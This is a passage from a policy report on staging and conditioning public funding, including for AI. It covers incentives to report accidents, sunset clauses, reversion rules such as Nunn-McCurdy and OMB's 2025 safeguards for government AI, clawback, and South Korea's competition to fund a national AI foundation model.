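All these schemes depend on information from the people they might punish. Suppose two hospitals each have 20 infections, and statisticians predicted 16 for each. One tests every patient with a fever and finds 19, so its ratio of detected to predicted infections is 1.19. The other tests less and finds 12, for a ratio of 0.75. The more careful hospital is therefore closer to a penalty. If teaching hospitals test more, this may explain part of the gap that Serpa and colleagues found.

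Medicare discourages hospitals from withholding data. A hospital that does not submit its figures for one kind of infection, and has no waiver, gets the worst possible score on that measure, according to the California Hospital Association. This rule would make no difference to Hospital A, whose surgical infections already earn it the worst possible score. Medicare also has a separate quality-reporting programme, and in fiscal year 2027 payment rates rise by 1.5% instead of 2.3% for hospitals that fail it (HFMA, 2026). That 0.8-point difference is nearly as large as the 1% penalty for bad results. Neither rule addresses hospitals that submit complete forms but don't look very hard for infections.

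The Energy Department rewards contractors that report their own accidents, but not reliably. Suppose the contractor that earned $40 million has an accident that would normally cost it half its fee, or $20 million. If it hides the accident and the department finds out, it could lose the $20 million plus up to $4.4 million for failing to report. If reporting brings no reduction in the penalty, the contractor can expect to lose less money by hiding the accident unless the chance of discovery is above 82%. If reporting cuts the penalty to $10.4 million, that threshold falls to 43%. If concealment also put the entire fee at risk, it would fall to 26%.

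Contractors have other reasons to report, including the criminal law, but the discount matters a great deal, and the clause requires the official only to consider it. The department could promise a fixed discount for prompt reports. It could also move concealment of a serious accident from the lowest category to the first degree, where it already puts failure to report a Top Secret leak.

The pathogen policy relies more on fear. A scientist who realises that an experiment may have become dangerous must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Anyone who fails to "recognize and report" such a result could lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years, so an honest mistake could be punished like a lie. The policy promises nothing to scientists who report on time, and they may still lose the project. Gronvall believes the government means to scare people away from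 infectious disease research. Whatever the intention, the safest choice for a young scientist is to study something else, which reduces the number of reports without making any experiment safer.

Rules on reporting ordinary laboratory accidents are also changing. NIH-funded institutions must now report "significant" problems within 30 days and certain exposures immediately, and anyone can request the reports under freedom of information law. A draft that NIH (2026) opened for comment until October 19 would add a standard form and replace the general wording with a list of specific events, such as any infection that a worker may have caught in the laboratory and any incident in a high-containment laboratory. A biosafety officer would then have less room to decide that an embarrassing accident was not significant, and less reason to fear that reporting it would look like admitting something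 worse.

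## Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes legislators judge the funding programme itself, whereas under the schemes described so far, whoever receives the money is judged, such as a rocket company or a hospital.

### The parts of a sunset clause

Texas has run one of the best-known sunset systems since 1977. Its legislature has scheduled reviews of 134 agencies and other public bodies, most of which will close unless legislators pass a bill to continue them. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) explains the process and reproduces the law behind it.

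The legislature can renew an agency for up to 12 years at a time. The end date also applies to the agency's advisory committees, but most courts and universities are exempt. About two years before the date, the agency submits a self-evaluation to the commission, which has ten legislators and two members of the public. The commission's staff investigate the agency, collect public comments and publish recommendations. They first ask whether the state still needs the agency, and their other questions now include how it uses and oversees AI systems. The commission then holds a public hearing and votes on what to recommend, but only the full legislature can renew the agency, and the governor can veto the bill.

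If no bill passes, the agency keeps its powers for up to a year while it winds up its work. Its contracts and debts stay enforceable, and the governor must choose another agency to honour them. Suppose our ministry's AI programme expires while the hospital laboratory is in the second year of a three-year agreement. Under a rule like the Texas one, the laboratory could still earn its remaining tranches. If the clause did not mention existing agreements, the laboratory would have to plan for losing that money and might dismiss staff before the vote.

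### What stops when something expires

In the United States, a law usually creates an agency and describes its work. An *authorisation of appropriations*, in the same law or a later one, gives Congress guidance on how much to spend on that work, often only up to a particular year. The money comes from appropriations, which Congress normally passes every year. An end date's effect depends on which of these it applies to.

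| What expires | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A law that grants powers or protections | The powers or protections end | A US cybersecurity law in 2025 |
| An authorisation of appropriations | Often nothing, because Congress keeps providing money | Hundreds of US programmes |
| An appropriation | Much of the agency's work stops until Congress provides more money | Many US agencies, if Congress does not act by December 11, 2026 |
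| An agency | It closes, though another agency may take over its work | The Texas Lottery Commission in 2025 |

The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counted 1,447 authorisations that had lapsed before the 2026 financial year began. Congress still provided $494 billion for activities under 512 of them. House and Senate rules can block spending that lacks a current authorisation, but members have often waived those rules. The office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024* found that 49% of the expired authorisations had lapsed at least ten years earlier, the oldest in 1980. The totals are approximate because analysts must match each authorisation to later spending and often cannot find a clear link.

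Congress can ignore the end date on a programme's recommended budget because the programme keeps receiving money after that date. Such a date would probably change little for a public AI programme, so a sunset clause would have to end the ministry's power to make new grants.

### The case for an end date

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) traces the main arguments to the founding of the United States. Alexander Hamilton defended the constitutional rule that Congress can fund an army for only two years at a time. He argued that it would force members to reconsider the army regularly and vote in front of their constituents, and would give the opposition a chance to raise the alarm. In the first Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued that if a law had no end date, the president or a single chamber could block its repeal. With an end date, the president or either chamber can end the law by refusing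 to renew it.

Gersen thinks temporary laws especially suit newly recognised risks. Legislators know least about such a risk when they first act, and an end date makes them vote again once they know more. Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, argues that legislators and the public may also be more willing to support bold emergency measures with a clear end.

The value of sunset clauses depends on which programmes they end. Suppose a legislature sets up 100 programmes. After the first few years, 60 of them are good and would each gain the public another $10 million, while 40 are bad and would each lose $5 million. If the programmes are permanent, the legislature repeals only four of the bad ones. If they have end dates, it lets 20 of the bad ones expire, which saves $80 million more than the four repeals would. But it will also lose some good programmes through deadlock or a crowded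 calendar. If it loses more than eight of the 60, the sunset clauses do more harm than good.

### Lobbying, uncertainty and routine renewal

Gersen accepts that legislators may examine a renewal less closely than a new law, so a bad policy could be renewed repeatedly. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, is more critical and argues for a presumption against temporary laws. In her view, they give lawmakers little extra information or flexibility and make it harder for everyone else to plan.

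Tax law contains some of the worst sunset clauses. Official forecasts generally count the cost of a temporary tax cut only until it expires. A cut that costs $10 billion a year appears to cost $20 billion over a decade if it ends after two years, even if everyone expects Congress to renew it. Viswanathan (2007), in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*, argues that legislators use end dates to get around budget limits and pass tax cuts that are permanent in practice. Uncertainty about renewal also lets them extract favours from lobbyists who want the cuts to continue.

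Frequent renewals can also discourage investment. Suppose our laboratory could spend $3 million on testing equipment that would save it $1 million a year for five years, as long as the programme lasts. If the programme is certain to last five years, the laboratory gains $2 million by buying the equipment. If the programme must be renewed every year, with a 70% chance each time, the expected saving falls to about $2.8 million. That is less than the equipment costs, so the laboratory would be right not to buy it, even though each renewal is likely.

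### Fifty years of state sunset laws

Colorado passed one of the first state sunset laws in 1976, and about half the states adopted some version. By the 1990s enthusiasm had faded, and several states had repealed their laws or switched to performance audits, according to Ryan Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, published by the Archbridge Institute. It summarises a study by Quandt and Tanner Jones of about 60 years of state data, in which adopting a sunset law was associated with an average rise of 27% in economic output per person within ten years.

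That is far too large to be a believable effect of reviewing state agencies. The estimate shrinks considerably when Jones and Quandt exclude states that have no close match for comparison, and some groups of states show losses. The adopting states probably differed from the others in ways that affected their growth. The timing of the gains is more plausible. They tend to fade about five years after adoption, which Quandt attributes to early reviews eliminating the weakest agencies while the others learn to survive.

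The Texas record fits this pattern. *The Texas Sunset Review Process* (Mulverhill, 2017) reports that the process had abolished 38 agencies and programmes and consolidated 46 by July 2017. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* now puts the totals at 42 and 54. Abolitions have therefore slowed from about one a year over the first four decades to about one every two years since. The commission counts 603 reviews, or roughly 14 for each abolition.

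An agency's work may continue after the agency closes. In 2025 Texas's Sunset Advisory Commission criticised the Texas Lottery Commission for playing a passive role in critical functions. Legislators declined to renew the agency, but passed a separate law that moved the lottery and charitable bingo to the state's licensing department.

The reviews have changed agencies far more often than they have closed them. Since 2001, 80% of the commission's recommendations to the legislature have become law. After one review, Texas cut the number of alcohol licences and permits from 75 to 36. The commission estimates savings and revenue gains of $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar it has received. These are its own figures, and a total can depend heavily on one estimate. The commission expects the 2025 changes to save a net $135 million over five years, but its staff expect more than $147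 million from placing prisoners in rehabilitation programmes faster, so the other changes must together cost slightly more than they save.

The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that special interests have used the sunset process to make government bigger. The legislature has to pass a bill to keep an agency open, which makes that bill a good place to add unrelated provisions. The foundation wants to remove this "must pass" feature.

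Even without an end date, reviews can lead to changes, but they depend on officials taking them seriously. Frazier reports that nine US federal agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very little. A later study of hundreds of reviews at 22 agencies found that officials revised, clarified or removed text 90% of the time.

### The PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within seven weeks of the September 11, 2001, attacks and set several of its new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension and an intense debate, it made 14 of the 16 expiring sections permanent in March 2006 and gave the other two a new end date.

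One of those two, section 215, became the legal basis for collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Congress extended it several times before Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the practice in 2013. When the section next expired, in June 2015, Congress revived it only after banning the bulk collection of phone records. The section lapsed again in March 2020.

The end date guaranteed critics a vote, but the information that changed the result came from a leak, not from the earlier reviews. Legislators reviewing an AI programme would have a similar problem if the ministry had promised to keep every laboratory's test results secret.

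Political support probably mattered at least as much as evidence in whether laws lapsed or became permanent. In 1994, Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years, and the ban expired in 2004 despite proposals to make it permanent. Republicans controlled Congress both when the ban lapsed and when most of the surveillance powers became permanent.

### A cybersecurity law that keeps expiring

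The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits, including under competition law, when they share information about computer attacks with each other or the government. Congress limited it to ten years, and it lapsed on September 30, 2025. On November 12 Congress extended it to January 30, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025). It lapsed again for four days, until President Trump signed a bill extending it to the end of September, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). In September, a stopgap bill to fund federal agencies moved the expiration date to December 11, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

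The law has supporters in both parties and in the White House. But Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it, is blocking any long renewal that does not limit how officials may pressure social media companies over speech. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) describes a letter from 35 business groups asking Congress to add a ten-year extension to the annual defence bill. Only the House version of the bill contains one.

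The effects of the lapses are harder to establish. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warns that without the law, companies may share less and the market for some cybersecurity services may collapse. During the first lapse, a senior official said sharing was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025), but the official had a reason to reassure people. An opinion article in CyberScoop claimed that the number of warning signs shared through formal channels had fallen by more than 70%, but it cited only "preliminary data" from unnamed groups.

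Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share such information, gave Roll Call a more moderate account in October 2026. He had seen little change among companies already sharing, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged others from starting. Those companies would resemble the laboratory that decides not to buy equipment. The law may have limited the damage, since its text on GovInfo, the government's online library, keeps the protections in force for anything companies did before it expired. The February renewal also applied retroactively from the original end date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), but companies could not have counted on that during the first lapse.

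The end date was also supposed to give Congress a chance to update the law, which does not specifically address AI. Daniel thinks its definitions already cover much of what companies need, but would like to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs. Congress has now extended the law three times without making that change. The extensions have been too short to learn much from, and the dispute over speech has taken up time legislators could have spent on AI.

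### Sunset clauses for AI

Frazier recommends sunset clauses for AI laws because old rules can outlive the technology they were written for. US regulations, for example, require long-haul truckers to place warning triangles near a stopped truck, so a company with driverless trucks might have to pay someone to ride along and put them out. Frazier recognises that a vague clause can leave companies uncertain, and that a promised review may omit critical information. He suggests that legislators write down in advance how they will judge a law, and ask AI researchers and law schools to assess it before the vote.

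He also proposes "sunrise" clauses, under which a law takes effect only once the regulator has shown that it can enforce the law. California's privacy agency missed its deadlines for writing new rules, and a court then delayed enforcement of those rules. In a funding programme, a sunrise clause could stop the ministry from signing grants with safety milestones until it had appointed a verifier able to test the systems.

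Frazier's main concern is regulation that slows progress, so an expired rule worries him less than an outdated one. For AI safety, the effect of expiry depends on what the law does. If a law requiring safety tests expires, developers can release systems without them, whereas if a law funding AI development expires, the ministry stops paying for new work. An end date is therefore more cautious for funding than for safety rules. It also affects which side can more easily wait when the two bargain over renewal.

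### How long a programme should last

Gathering good evidence takes time. Suppose our ministry wants to know whether the hospital system reduces the share of urgent patients that staff miss from 5% to 4%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, at the usual standard of statistical significance, needs about 13,500 urgent patients, half of them assessed with the system and half without. If three hospitals together see 600 such patients a month, the trial takes more than 22 months.

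The legislature then needs time to review the programme. In Texas, an agency must submit its self-evaluation by September of one odd-numbered year, and legislators finish voting around June of the next odd-numbered year, 21 months later. On that timetable, legislators would vote on the ministry's programme more than three and a half years after the trial began. If the laboratory released a new model every year, they would be judging the programme by a model three generations old.

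A shorter term would not solve this problem by itself, because legislators would have to vote before the trial had finished. The ministry could instead run the trial in more hospitals. With 30 similar hospitals, it would have enough patients in just over two months, although a serious fault could reach ten times as many patients before anyone noticed. The ministry could also look for larger effects. If the system halved the share of missed patients, from 5% to 2.5%, a trial of about 1,800 patients would probably detect the change, and three hospitals could finish the trial in three months.

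Some questions about the programme stay relevant even after several new models. Legislators could ask whether verifiers found faults before hospitals did, whether laboratories fixed them, and whether the ministry withheld money when a laboratory missed a milestone.

The ministry could also set different end dates for different parts of the programme. The power to make grants might last five years, while the 95% test target would expire every year unless the ministry confirmed or replaced it. Officials could then update the test for new models without leaving laboratories unsure each year whether the whole programme would continue.

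### A fixed date or an event

A law can also expire when a specified event occurs. For example, the ministry's testing rules might end once half of all hospitals used a kind of AI system that the rules did not cover. The expiry date would then depend on the pace of technology, which legislators can't predict when they choose a fixed date. But somebody would have to decide what counts as a new kind of system and how many hospitals used it. A laboratory that disliked the rules could try to end them by relabelling its next model as a new kind of system.

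US health policy shows the uncertainty this can cause. In March 2020 Congress gave states extra money for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, if they kept existing members enrolled until the Covid-19 public health emergency ended. The federal government kept renewing the emergency for about 90 days at a time, so states could not tell when they would have to start checking who still qualified. In December 2022 Congress set a fixed end date instead, March 31, 2023.

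An AI programme could have a fixed end date and a list of events that would trigger an earlier review, such as a serious accident or a new model that existing tests cannot assess. Officials might still argue about whether such an event had happened, but if they wrongly decided that it had, the result would be an unnecessary review rather than the end of the programme.

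## Rules that apply when no decision is made

A sunset clause is one kind of reversion rule. Others take effect when a project fails a test or an official misses a deadline.

Suppose our hospital laboratory's grant requires the system to flag at least 95% of urgent cases in a yearly test. If it fails, hospitals must return to having nurses assess every patient, unless the health minister signs an exemption. The *trigger* is a score below 95%, the *finding* is the verifier's signed report of that score, the reversion point is assessment by nurses, and the *override* is the minister's exemption.

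A weakness in any of these parts can disable the rule. If the verifier never signs the report, for example, the system stays in use however badly it performed, so the ministry should treat a missing report as a trigger too.

### Why a harsh default can backfire

A severe reversion point can give too much power to whoever proposes the alternative, even though it looks safe because everyone will want to avoid it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) showed this in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, using a model in which an *agenda setter* proposes a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. A typical setter is a school superintendent who wants the largest budget that will pass.

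Suppose a voter wants spending of 100 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If rejecting the proposal leaves spending at 40, which is 60 too low, the setter can win approval for any budget up to 160, which is 60 too high. If rejection leaves no spending at all, the setter can get 200.

| Spending if the voter says no | Largest budget the setter can get |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 40 | 160 |
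| 80 | 120 |
| 100 | 100 |

Romer and Rosenthal prove that, even with many voters, lowering the default never reduces the budget that passes, as long as the default is below what the median voter wants.

They applied this to a sunset bill then before Congress, which would have required federal programmes to seek renewal every five years. They argued that the threat of closure helps the agency that runs a programme if most legislators would hate to see it close, so an agency might even prefer a low default.

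School budgets in Oregon later provided a test. Many districts had a default of zero or close to it, because state law tied the amount they could raise without a vote to their 1916 spending. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" let a district whose voters rejected its budget keep at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this sharply limited districts' ability to use the threat of a low default to win approval for relatively large budgets.

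The model assumes a single vote on a single proposal. The setter loses much of this power if legislators can put forward their own alternatives. But if the setter can keep making new proposals, a milder default may not help. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) finds that a setter who can adapt each proposal to the result of the previous vote gets her favourite outcome whatever the original default was.

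The same bargaining can weaken safety conditions. Suppose legislators prefer to renew the ministry's AI programme with strict testing, but would accept loose testing rather than lose the programme. If the ministry finds the strict tests a nuisance, it can propose a renewal with loose ones. Legislators will accept if the programme would otherwise close, but they can refuse if it would otherwise continue for another year with its existing budget and strict tests.

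### Weapons programmes that go over budget

The Nunn-McCurdy Act has one of the harshest defaults in US government. It began in the early 1980s as a requirement to tell Congress about cost overruns on major weapons. The main trigger is a rise in a programme's unit cost, the total cost of developing and buying the weapon, including construction, divided by the number bought.

| Type of breach | Rise over the current estimate | Rise over the original estimate |
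|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

A programme is in breach if it crosses either threshold in a row of the table. After a significant breach, the Defense Department only has to report to Congress. Since 2009, the law has presumed that a programme with a critical breach will end unless the defence secretary certifies that it should continue. The certificate must state that the programme is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do the job and that managers can control the cost. It must also state that the new cost estimates are reasonable and that the programme is a higher priority than those whose funding will be cut to pay for it.

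The statute, as published by GovInfo, bars the department from committing certain funds to the programme if no certificate arrives. If one does arrive, the department must still restructure the programme and withdraw its most recent milestone approval. By the Congressional Research Service's calculation in *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, up to 255 days can pass between a manager's first suspicion of a critical breach and the certificate.

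The same study counts 37 breaches from 2007 to 2015, of which 24 were critical. According to *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, only four programmes ended through the act. A significant breach does not put a programme at risk of termination, so it is fairer to compare the four with the 24 critical breaches, a ratio of about one in six.

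The act may also have made managers more careful before costs rose too far. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) reports an average of 2.4 breaches a year over the decade from 2012, compared with about 5.7 a year over the 13 years from 1997. But better cost estimates, tighter budgets and fewer new programmes could explain much of that fall. Some analysts also suspect that managers take steps to avoid reporting a breach.

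At first, the department could avoid a breach by raising the estimate against which it measured costs. Congress closed that loophole in 2006 by requiring costs to be measured against the original estimate as well. The trigger can also apply to programmes that it shouldn't. When the department cut its order for a small guided bomb from 24,000 to 12,600, the price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000. But the fixed development costs were now spread over fewer bombs, so the official unit cost rose by 17%, enough for a significant breach.

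### The Sentinel missile

The Sentinel is a nuclear missile that Northrop Grumman is developing to replace the Minuteman III, which entered service in 1970. In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the cost of each missile had risen by at least 37%, from $118 million to $162 million in 2020 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

The Pentagon certified the programme in July 2024, when it expected even a modified version to cost $140.9 billion, 81% more than it had estimated in September 2020. William LaPlante, the official who signed the certificate, was also responsible for deciding whether the programme could move to its next stage. He withdrew its approval for full development, known as Milestone B, and told the Air Force to restructure it.

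Work and funding continued after the program lost its approval. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Northrop Checks Off Sentinel Milestones While Still Working on Program Restructure* reports that Congress added about $2.5 billion to the $3.7 billion the Air Force requested for 2026. By April 2026, Northrop Grumman was producing rocket motors for the first test flights and building a prototype silo. The Air Force now plans to build new silos instead of reusing the old ones. Losey (2026), in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*, reports that the first missiles should be ready in the early 2030s rather than 2029.

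In February, the general in charge of the Sentinel programme said, "I don't foresee any funding challenges" (Defense One, 2026). The new cost figures were still not ready in September (Aviation Week, *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*, 2026). On December 5, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026) described a new approval as near, so the programme has gone almost two and a half years without one.

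The threat of termination was weak because few people in charge were willing to carry it out. Congress requires the Air Force to keep at least 400 land-based nuclear missiles on alert, and without the Sentinel it would have to do so with ageing Minuteman missiles. The officials making the decision did not think the country could extend the Minuteman's life or manage without land-based missiles, though some critics do. They therefore accepted a far more expensive programme, like the voter who accepts 200 to avoid zero. The review did force the Air Force to redesign the launch sites, the most expensive part, but a review without the threat of termination might have done the same.

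### Automatic budget cuts

Congress has twice passed laws that would cut spending automatically if it did not reduce the deficit enough. The first, the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985 (Gramm-Rudman-Hollings), set deficit targets that fell to zero by 1991. If the forecast deficit was too far above the target, cuts would fall on both defence and domestic programmes, with exemptions for some, such as Social Security pensions. The Act's supporters hoped that both parties would dislike these cuts enough to agree on something better.

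The 1985 Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act gave the final say on the size of automatic spending cuts to the head of the GAO. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that he could not exercise this executive power because Congress could remove him. The next year Congress gave the job to the White House budget office and postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993. The trigger for the cuts was also weak because it depended on forecasts. Optimistic assumptions could bring the projected deficit under the target, and so could moving a military payday into a different financial year.

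By 1990 the law called for cutting many programmes by roughly a third. Congress and President George H. W. Bush instead agreed on a new budget law that replaced the deficit targets with spending limits. In 1991, the original law's target year for a balanced budget, the deficit was about $269 billion.

The Budget Control Act of 2011 used the same threat. A committee of six Republicans and six Democrats had to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years, or automatic cuts would make up the difference, half of them from defence. The committee gave up that November. Congress delayed the cuts by two months and reduced the first year's amount, but they began on March 1, 2013. That April, unpaid leave for air traffic controllers delayed flights, and about a week later Congress let the aviation agency move money to end the leave. Congress later passed deals that relaxed the limits on annual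 spending but kept a smaller automatic cut to Medicare payments.

Automatic cuts that would hurt both sides can still fail to force a compromise if each side finds the compromise worse. Suppose each party rates the harm from the cuts at 5, and the harm from the concession it would have to make, such as higher taxes or lower benefits, at 7. Both then prefer the cuts. If they rated the harm from the cuts at 9, both would prefer a deal, but the easiest deal would be to cancel the cuts. The cuts threatened in 1990 were so large that Congress replaced them, while those of 2013 were small enough that Congress let them take effect.

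### The deadline for government AI

In April 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, applied a reversion rule to the government's own AI in memorandum M-25-21. The rule covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Our hospital system would probably count if a federal agency used it, because OMB presumes that AI used to assess patients' risks is high-impact.

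Agencies had 365 days to put safeguards in place, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. If a high-impact use did not comply, the agency had to "safely discontinue" it. But an agency could keep using the AI without all the safeguards in any of these ways:

- It could decide that the AI was not high-impact after all.
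- It could run the AI as a pilot of limited size and length, if its chief AI officer approved.
- Its chief AI officer could waive a safeguard that would increase risks overall or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer had to report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and confirm it every year.

The AI risk management deadline for federal agencies was April 3, 2026. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and checked agencies' published lists of AI uses.

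| Agency | What it did |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on safeguards for 90 high-impact uses in operation; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | Said it had paused or ended every use that fell short |
| State | Retired one high-impact use |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its high-impact uses in operation |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system; another high-impact use still lacked some safeguards |
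| NASA | Kept its one high-impact use, although an independent review was unfinished |

Five departments, including Justice, Health and Homeland Security, had neither published an update nor answered the reporters. Homeland Security had been partly shut down for more than 50 days because Congress had not funded it. The shutdown was itself the result of a reversion rule, and it may have slowed the department's compliance with the one for AI. But agencies had been working on similar safeguards since March 2024. Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy* describes an earlier deadline, December 1, 2024, which agencies could ask to extend.

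FedScoop described only one waiver in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos that the Energy Department did not class as high-impact. Agencies had little reason to ask for waivers when they could reclassify a use instead. Some of the reclassifications look reasonable. The two uses that the Energy Department reclassified were general office assistants from Microsoft, which may never be the main basis for a decision about anyone.

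Others are harder to defend. Homeland Security published its list in July, more than three months late, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Its border agency downgraded a tool for checking travellers' identities without giving a reason and deleted what it had written about the safeguards. Its immigration enforcement agency relabelled a licence plate reader as a pilot, although it had been in use since September 2025. It also retired two high-impact tools, one that scored how likely immigrants were to abscond and one that screened job applications. It may have retired them because of the rule, or because they did not work well.

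The arguments then moved to which AI uses count as high-impact. In August the government's personnel office advised that some AI used to evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses. Its inspector general told it in September to classify its AI better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

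Each agency assessed its own AI, decided whether the rule applied and granted its own waivers. The memorandum requires agencies to publish a summary and justification of every waiver and of every decision that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, but some of these decisions had no explanation. A ministry that copied this rule could keep a system in the stricter category until an outside reviewer approved the change. Reclassifying a system would then take at least as much effort as requesting a waiver.

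### Choosing the reversion point

A ministry has several options if a new version of the hospital system fails its yearly test.

| Reversion point | What would happen | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | Hospitals switch the system off and payments end | Officials may override it to avoid the disruption |
| Lower funding | The ministry pays only for salaries and repairs | A laboratory that expects to fail again gains from delay |
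| Restricted use | A nurse checks every decision the system makes | Busy staff may stop checking carefully |
| Last approved stage | Hospitals return to last year's version | There may be no earlier version, or it may no longer work |

Suppose the health minister estimates that leaving the faulty version in use for a year would do $3 million of harm. Switching it off would do $5 million of harm, because hospitals rely on it and nurses would need time to take over. Adding a nurse's check would cost $1 million, and going back to last year's version would cost $500,000. If the rule requires a full stop, a minister who wants to limit the harm will override the rule and leave the faulty version in use. If the rule requires either of the cheaper options, the minister will let the rule take effect, so the milder rule protects patients better.

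A full stop makes sense when the danger is much greater. If the test had found that the system could leak every patient's records, leaving it in use might cause $50 million of harm, and the minister would have no reason to save it. The ministry could therefore write two triggers, one that stops the system entirely for the most serious faults and one that returns it to the last approved version for the rest.

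Returning to an earlier version is easier for software than for missiles, because a hospital can keep a working copy of the old software. When the Sentinel missile lost its approval, the only fallback was the missile it was meant to replace. The hospital laboratory would have to maintain the old version and keep its security up to date, and the ministry should include that cost in the grant.

Permission and money can also have different defaults. If the verifier is late, the ministry could keep the new version out of hospitals until the test is finished but still pay half of the laboratory's running costs. If those costs are $2 million a year, the half payments would total $250,000 over three months. The staff would keep their jobs, and patients would not be exposed to an untested system. The half payments need a time limit, or a laboratory with a bad system could collect them indefinitely.

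### Taking money back

Clawback works like a reversion rule for past payments. For example, a grant might require the laboratory to repay $3 million if it breaks a safety condition. The laboratory would probably have spent the money by then, so it could repay only from its other funds.

A company that has run out of money can repay almost nothing. Suppose the laboratory is a small company that closes with $1 million in assets, including $600,000 of computers pledged to a bank as collateral. The bank takes the computers. Creditors without collateral share the other $400,000. They are owed $5 million in total, including $3 million owed to the ministry. The ministry gets $240,000, or 8% of what it is owed, before legal fees.

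The US government had this problem with Solyndra, a solar panel maker that borrowed more than $500 million under a federal loan guarantee. When the company ran short of cash in 2011, the Energy Department let private investors who put in another $75 million be repaid ahead of the government, hoping the new money would save the company. Solyndra went bankrupt later that year, and taxpayers lost most of the loan.

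Recovering money from a solvent recipient can be just as difficult. If repaying $3 million would force a university to dismiss the only team able to repair the hospital system, the minister has a strong reason to waive the debt. The threat of repayment is then too harsh to be credible, like a threat to end all funding. It also gives the laboratory a reason to hide the fault that would trigger repayment. A government can also give up its claim for reasons unrelated to the recipient's conduct, as US officials reportedly planned to do for Intel.

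A funder can protect itself better before it pays, such as by requiring a guarantee under which a bank repays the money if the recipient does not. At a fee of 2% a year, a guarantee for $1.5 million would cost $90,000 over three years. A bank may also ask a small company to set aside cash as security.

The ministry can also hold back part of the grant. If it holds back $600,000, it keeps the full amount even if the laboratory goes bankrupt. To recover as much through clawback, at a recovery rate of 8%, it would need a claim of $7.5 million, which is more than the whole grant. Clawback is still useful for fraud discovered after the last payment, when the ministry has nothing left to withhold.

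## How South Korea, Britain and the European Union stage public money for AI

Governments have begun to release public money for AI itself in stages. South Korea eliminates teams from a national competition, Britain's research agency designed an award with strict safety requirements and then withdrew the award, and the European Union plans to pay for computing only after new data centres open.

### South Korea's competition

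South Korea launched its national AI foundation model project in June 2025. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model that others can adapt to particular tasks. The science ministry wanted Korean models to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's best, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The ministry chose five teams and planned to narrow them to two over three evaluations.

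The teams receive data and the use of GPUs, the chips that train AI models. For the third stage, each team gets the use of GPUs that would cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent for six months, according to a ministry briefing reported in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (안, 2026). Computing time is harder to divert than cash, and the ministry can stop supplying it without having to recover anything.

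In January 2026 the ministry scored the teams out of 100. Benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) counted for 40 points, a panel of ten outside experts for 35 and a group of users for 25. LG AI Research led with 90.2, against an average of 79.7. The ministry eliminated two teams, NC AI and Naver Cloud. The project's originality rule required teams to retrain open-source components from scratch, and Naver had not done so for those it used to process video and audio. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that Naver was disqualified for this reason.

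The ministry had planned for four teams to continue, but only three were left, so it opened a separate competition for the remaining place. Eliminated teams could apply, though Naver declined. The start-up Motif Technologies won the place. Critics objected that the government had changed its own rules.

### How the benchmark leader lost

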